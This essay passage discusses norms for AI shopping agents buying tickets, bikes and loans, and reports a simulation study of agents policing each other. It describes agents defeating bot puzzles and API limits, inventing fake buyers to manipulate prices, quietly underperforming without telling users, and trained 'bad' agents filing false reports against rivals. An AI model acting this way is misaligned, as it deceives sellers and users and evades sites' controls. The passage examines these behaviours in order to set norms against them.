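Many limits on people are physical and unwritten. Pattison and colleagues note that developers can confine an agent to tasks its user would be "able and entitled to perform", but people are entitled to do some things they are not able to do. A fan is entitled to check a resale site every second of the day but can't. A lender with $1,000 is entitled to put $25 into each of 40 loans within a second of their listing, but people without programs could not do this on Prosper in March 2013. If the norm covers only what users are entitled to do, agents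 keep their speed advantage. Limiting agents to what users are able to do as well would rule out much of what people want them for, although an agent working at a person's pace would still save its user time.

An agent buying the bike may have stricter limits than its user. Many human buyers would pretend to have seen a cheaper bike down the road. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do that, even for a user who would do it himself.

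#### Do not get round controls

A ticket site may use a puzzle to keep programs out of the queue. An agent that solves it defeats that purpose and, in the United States, may also break the BOTS Act. Prosper limits what outside programs can do through its API, so an agent shouldn't get around those limits by posing as a person on the ordinary website. In India, an agent that sent nine orders a second through each of three brokers would evade the registration rule, even though it stayed under the threshold of ten orders a second with each broker.

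Suppose the bike's owner lists it on eBay, which bans agents from buying for people without eBay's permission. Under this norm, an agent must obey every control, so it could not buy the bike even if the owner would be glad to sell to it. The norm is flawed because it gives websites the power that Pattison and colleagues want to limit, even when a site blocks agents mainly to protect its advertising.

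The alternative is for each agent to judge which controls deserve respect, and an agent built to please its user would tend to find fault with any control that blocked her. In a more modest version, the agent would stop, tell its user what blocked it, and let her finish by hand. This leaves the decision to her, much as the appeals court that ruled for Perplexity treated the shopper as the one who enters Amazon's site.

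#### Do not multiply identities

The strongest case for this norm is tickets. In the earlier example of a draw with ten million entrants, one entry had a 3.5% chance, and ten entries under ten names would have about a 30% chance. Few fans would fill in ten forms by hand, but an agent could do it in a minute, perhaps without its user having thought of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. An agent would be making a similar mistake if it was told to get tickets and signed up the user's relatives.

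An agent buying a bike can use false names to lie about demand. If the owner asks $60, the agent could send offers of $30, $32 and $35 from three invented people so that its user's offer of $42 looks generous. In share trading, one person with several accounts can trade with himself to make a share look popular. Extra names matter less for a loan that goes to the first lender with enough money, unless the site limits how much each person may lend.

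The norm still allows one user to run many agents under one real name. Fifty agents could write to 50 bike sellers at once, and 49 of the sellers would spend part of an evening answering someone who bought a bike elsewhere. Employers have a similar problem with large numbers of AI-written job applications.

#### Slow down, or hand back to the user

When a good is meant to be shared among people, an agent could buy at a person's speed, or remind its user when the sale opens and let her buy it herself. An obvious example is a first-come, first-served sale of cheap concert tickets with a four-ticket limit. The low price and the limit both suggest that the artist wants ordinary fans to get the seats.

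An agent trading shares, by contrast, has no reason to hold back. Nobody has set shares aside for people, and an investor whose agent waited a minute before withdrawing an out-of-date offer would lose money to a faster firm. An agent also has no reason to hold back in Prosper's pool for small lenders, because Prosper itself gave those lenders automatic tools, even though the pool looks meant for people.

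An agent doesn't need to hold back from buying a bike listed at $60 unless the owner is really giving something away. Suppose she offers it for $10 because she would like a local child to have it. The buyer's purpose then matters more than the agent's speed. An agent that replies within a second for a man who resells bikes takes something meant for somebody else. If the same agent were acting for a child's mother who works nights, it would be doing what the owner hoped.

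An agent following the norm therefore has to guess what the seller intends. Sellers could remove the need to guess by announcing that a sale is for people buying by hand, but a seller willing to do that could usually hold a draw instead.

### Loyalty to the user

A person who pays for an agent expects it to be on her side. Human agents, such as brokers, have long had a legal duty of loyalty, and Pattison and colleagues want AI agents to have it too. An agent that lets a stranger have the ticket seems to break that duty.

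An agent can be loyal without doing everything that would help the person it represents. A lawyer who refuses to lie in court has not betrayed her client. Similarly, an AI agent can refuse to invent identities or bypass controls without being disloyal, since its user wasn't entitled to do those things herself. Deliberately slowing down is harder to defend, because the agent gives up an advantage its user may lawfully have.

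It would be worse if the agent held back without telling its user. Employees in Project Deal rated the deals made by their weaker agents as just as fair as those made by stronger ones, so users might never notice that an agent was holding back. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so, and not to pass off deliberately poor work as its best. An agent that follows this advice could tell the user before the sale that it won't race for the ticket, so that she could buy it herself or use another agent.

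OpenAI has another reason for caution, because *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal on their own. An agent that sacrificed its user's interests whenever it judged a stranger more deserving would come close to doing that, and it would usually know too little to judge. For example, a well-paid fan with a free morning may be buying by hand while a nurse on shift uses an agent.

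### When only some agents hold back

Restraint may also just pass the gains to other buyers. In a first-come, first-served sale, holding back does no good until nearly everyone does it. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of shoes, suppose there are 1,000 buyers and all of them have agents. If 900 of those agents leave the buying to their users, the other 100 can take every pair, and the people buying by hand get nothing. If 940 hold back, 40 pairs remain for 940 people, a chance of about 4% each, compared with 10% in a fair lottery.

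In a lottery, by contrast, each false entry an agent doesn't send improves everyone else's chances. In the shoe lottery described earlier, removing half of the false entries raised an honest entrant's chance from 5% to about 6.7%, and never sending them would have the same effect. A norm against entering under multiple identities is therefore worth following even when others break it, which is mostly not true of a norm against racing.

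Changing the market can also change how agents behave. A seller that switches from a queue to a random draw ends the race to be first and makes it worthwhile for the remaining agents to behave well.

Norms among developers might spread if a few companies supplied most agents. But a company whose agent refused to race could lose customers to one whose agent didn't, and anyone can build an agent on a freely available model. Anthropic asks Claude to give a harm less weight the more likely it is to happen anyway. If every agent in a queue reasoned this way, each could justify racing on the grounds that the others would race anyway.

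### People who depend on an agent

For some disabled people, an agent is the only practical way to use a website. A man who can't use his hands may need several minutes to fill in a form that others finish in one, and a blind woman may be unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to stop programs. If an agent hands the purchase back to either of them, it has in effect refused to help.

Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers, programs that read a web page aloud. It would be odd to welcome software that reads out the ticket form and ban software that fills it in. Slowing the agent down is better for a disabled fan than having it hand the form back to her, because an agent that takes a minute over the form gives her roughly the speed of other fans. If the agent isn't allowed past a puzzle, though, slowing down doesn't help, and the site needs another way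 to check that she is a real customer.

If an exemption covered only disabled users, either anyone could claim it or people would have to prove a disability to buy a concert ticket. A ticket draw that stays open for a week avoids this problem, because nobody needs to be quick and an agent can fill in the form for anyone.

### Whether agents would keep to the norms

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents police one another. In each simulation, agents competed for 15 rounds at advertising on social media, running rival chatbots, or fishing in a shared lake. The agents had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products, and could report rivals that broke them. Ye and Steinhardt made half of the agents "bad", either by training them on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the task or by telling them to win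 at all costs.

The specially trained agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones, despite instructions to follow them. They also used the reporting system against their competitors. In the first version, any report removed the accused agent from the game, and bad advertisers and chatbots filed so many false reports that good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the specially trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, apparently because a rival who overfishes does leave fewer fish for the others.

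A ticket sale is more like the advertising game, because removing any rival improves an agent's chances, even if the rival has done nothing wrong. A ticket site that invites agents to report one another should therefore expect false reports.

Checking each report with a small AI model helped, but a lying agent could try again in the next round. Removing any agent that filed a false report stopped that but also punished honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random would have. The most reliable method weighted each agent by a reputation based on its record. It came first or second among the five methods in 11 of 12 tests.

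Every agent starts with a score of 0.67. The system checks an accused agent once its accusers' scores add up to 0.67, so a single report from a newcomer is enough. Each false report counts more heavily than the last. Suppose the first counts three times as much as a correct report, the second six times, and so on. An agent with five correct reports and five false ones would then score 0.13, and it would take six such agents to trigger a check. If false reports counted the same as correct ones, the agent would score 0.54, and two such agents would be enough.

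Real markets would be harder to police than these games. The games had only good and bad agents, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to fool the model doing the checking. In a ticket sale, an agent couldn't easily see whether a rival had one account or 50. Most importantly, an agent that lost its place in the simulation stayed out, but on a real site its owner could open a new account and start again at 0.67. A reputation system would therefore need the same identity checks that ticket sellers have struggled to enforce.
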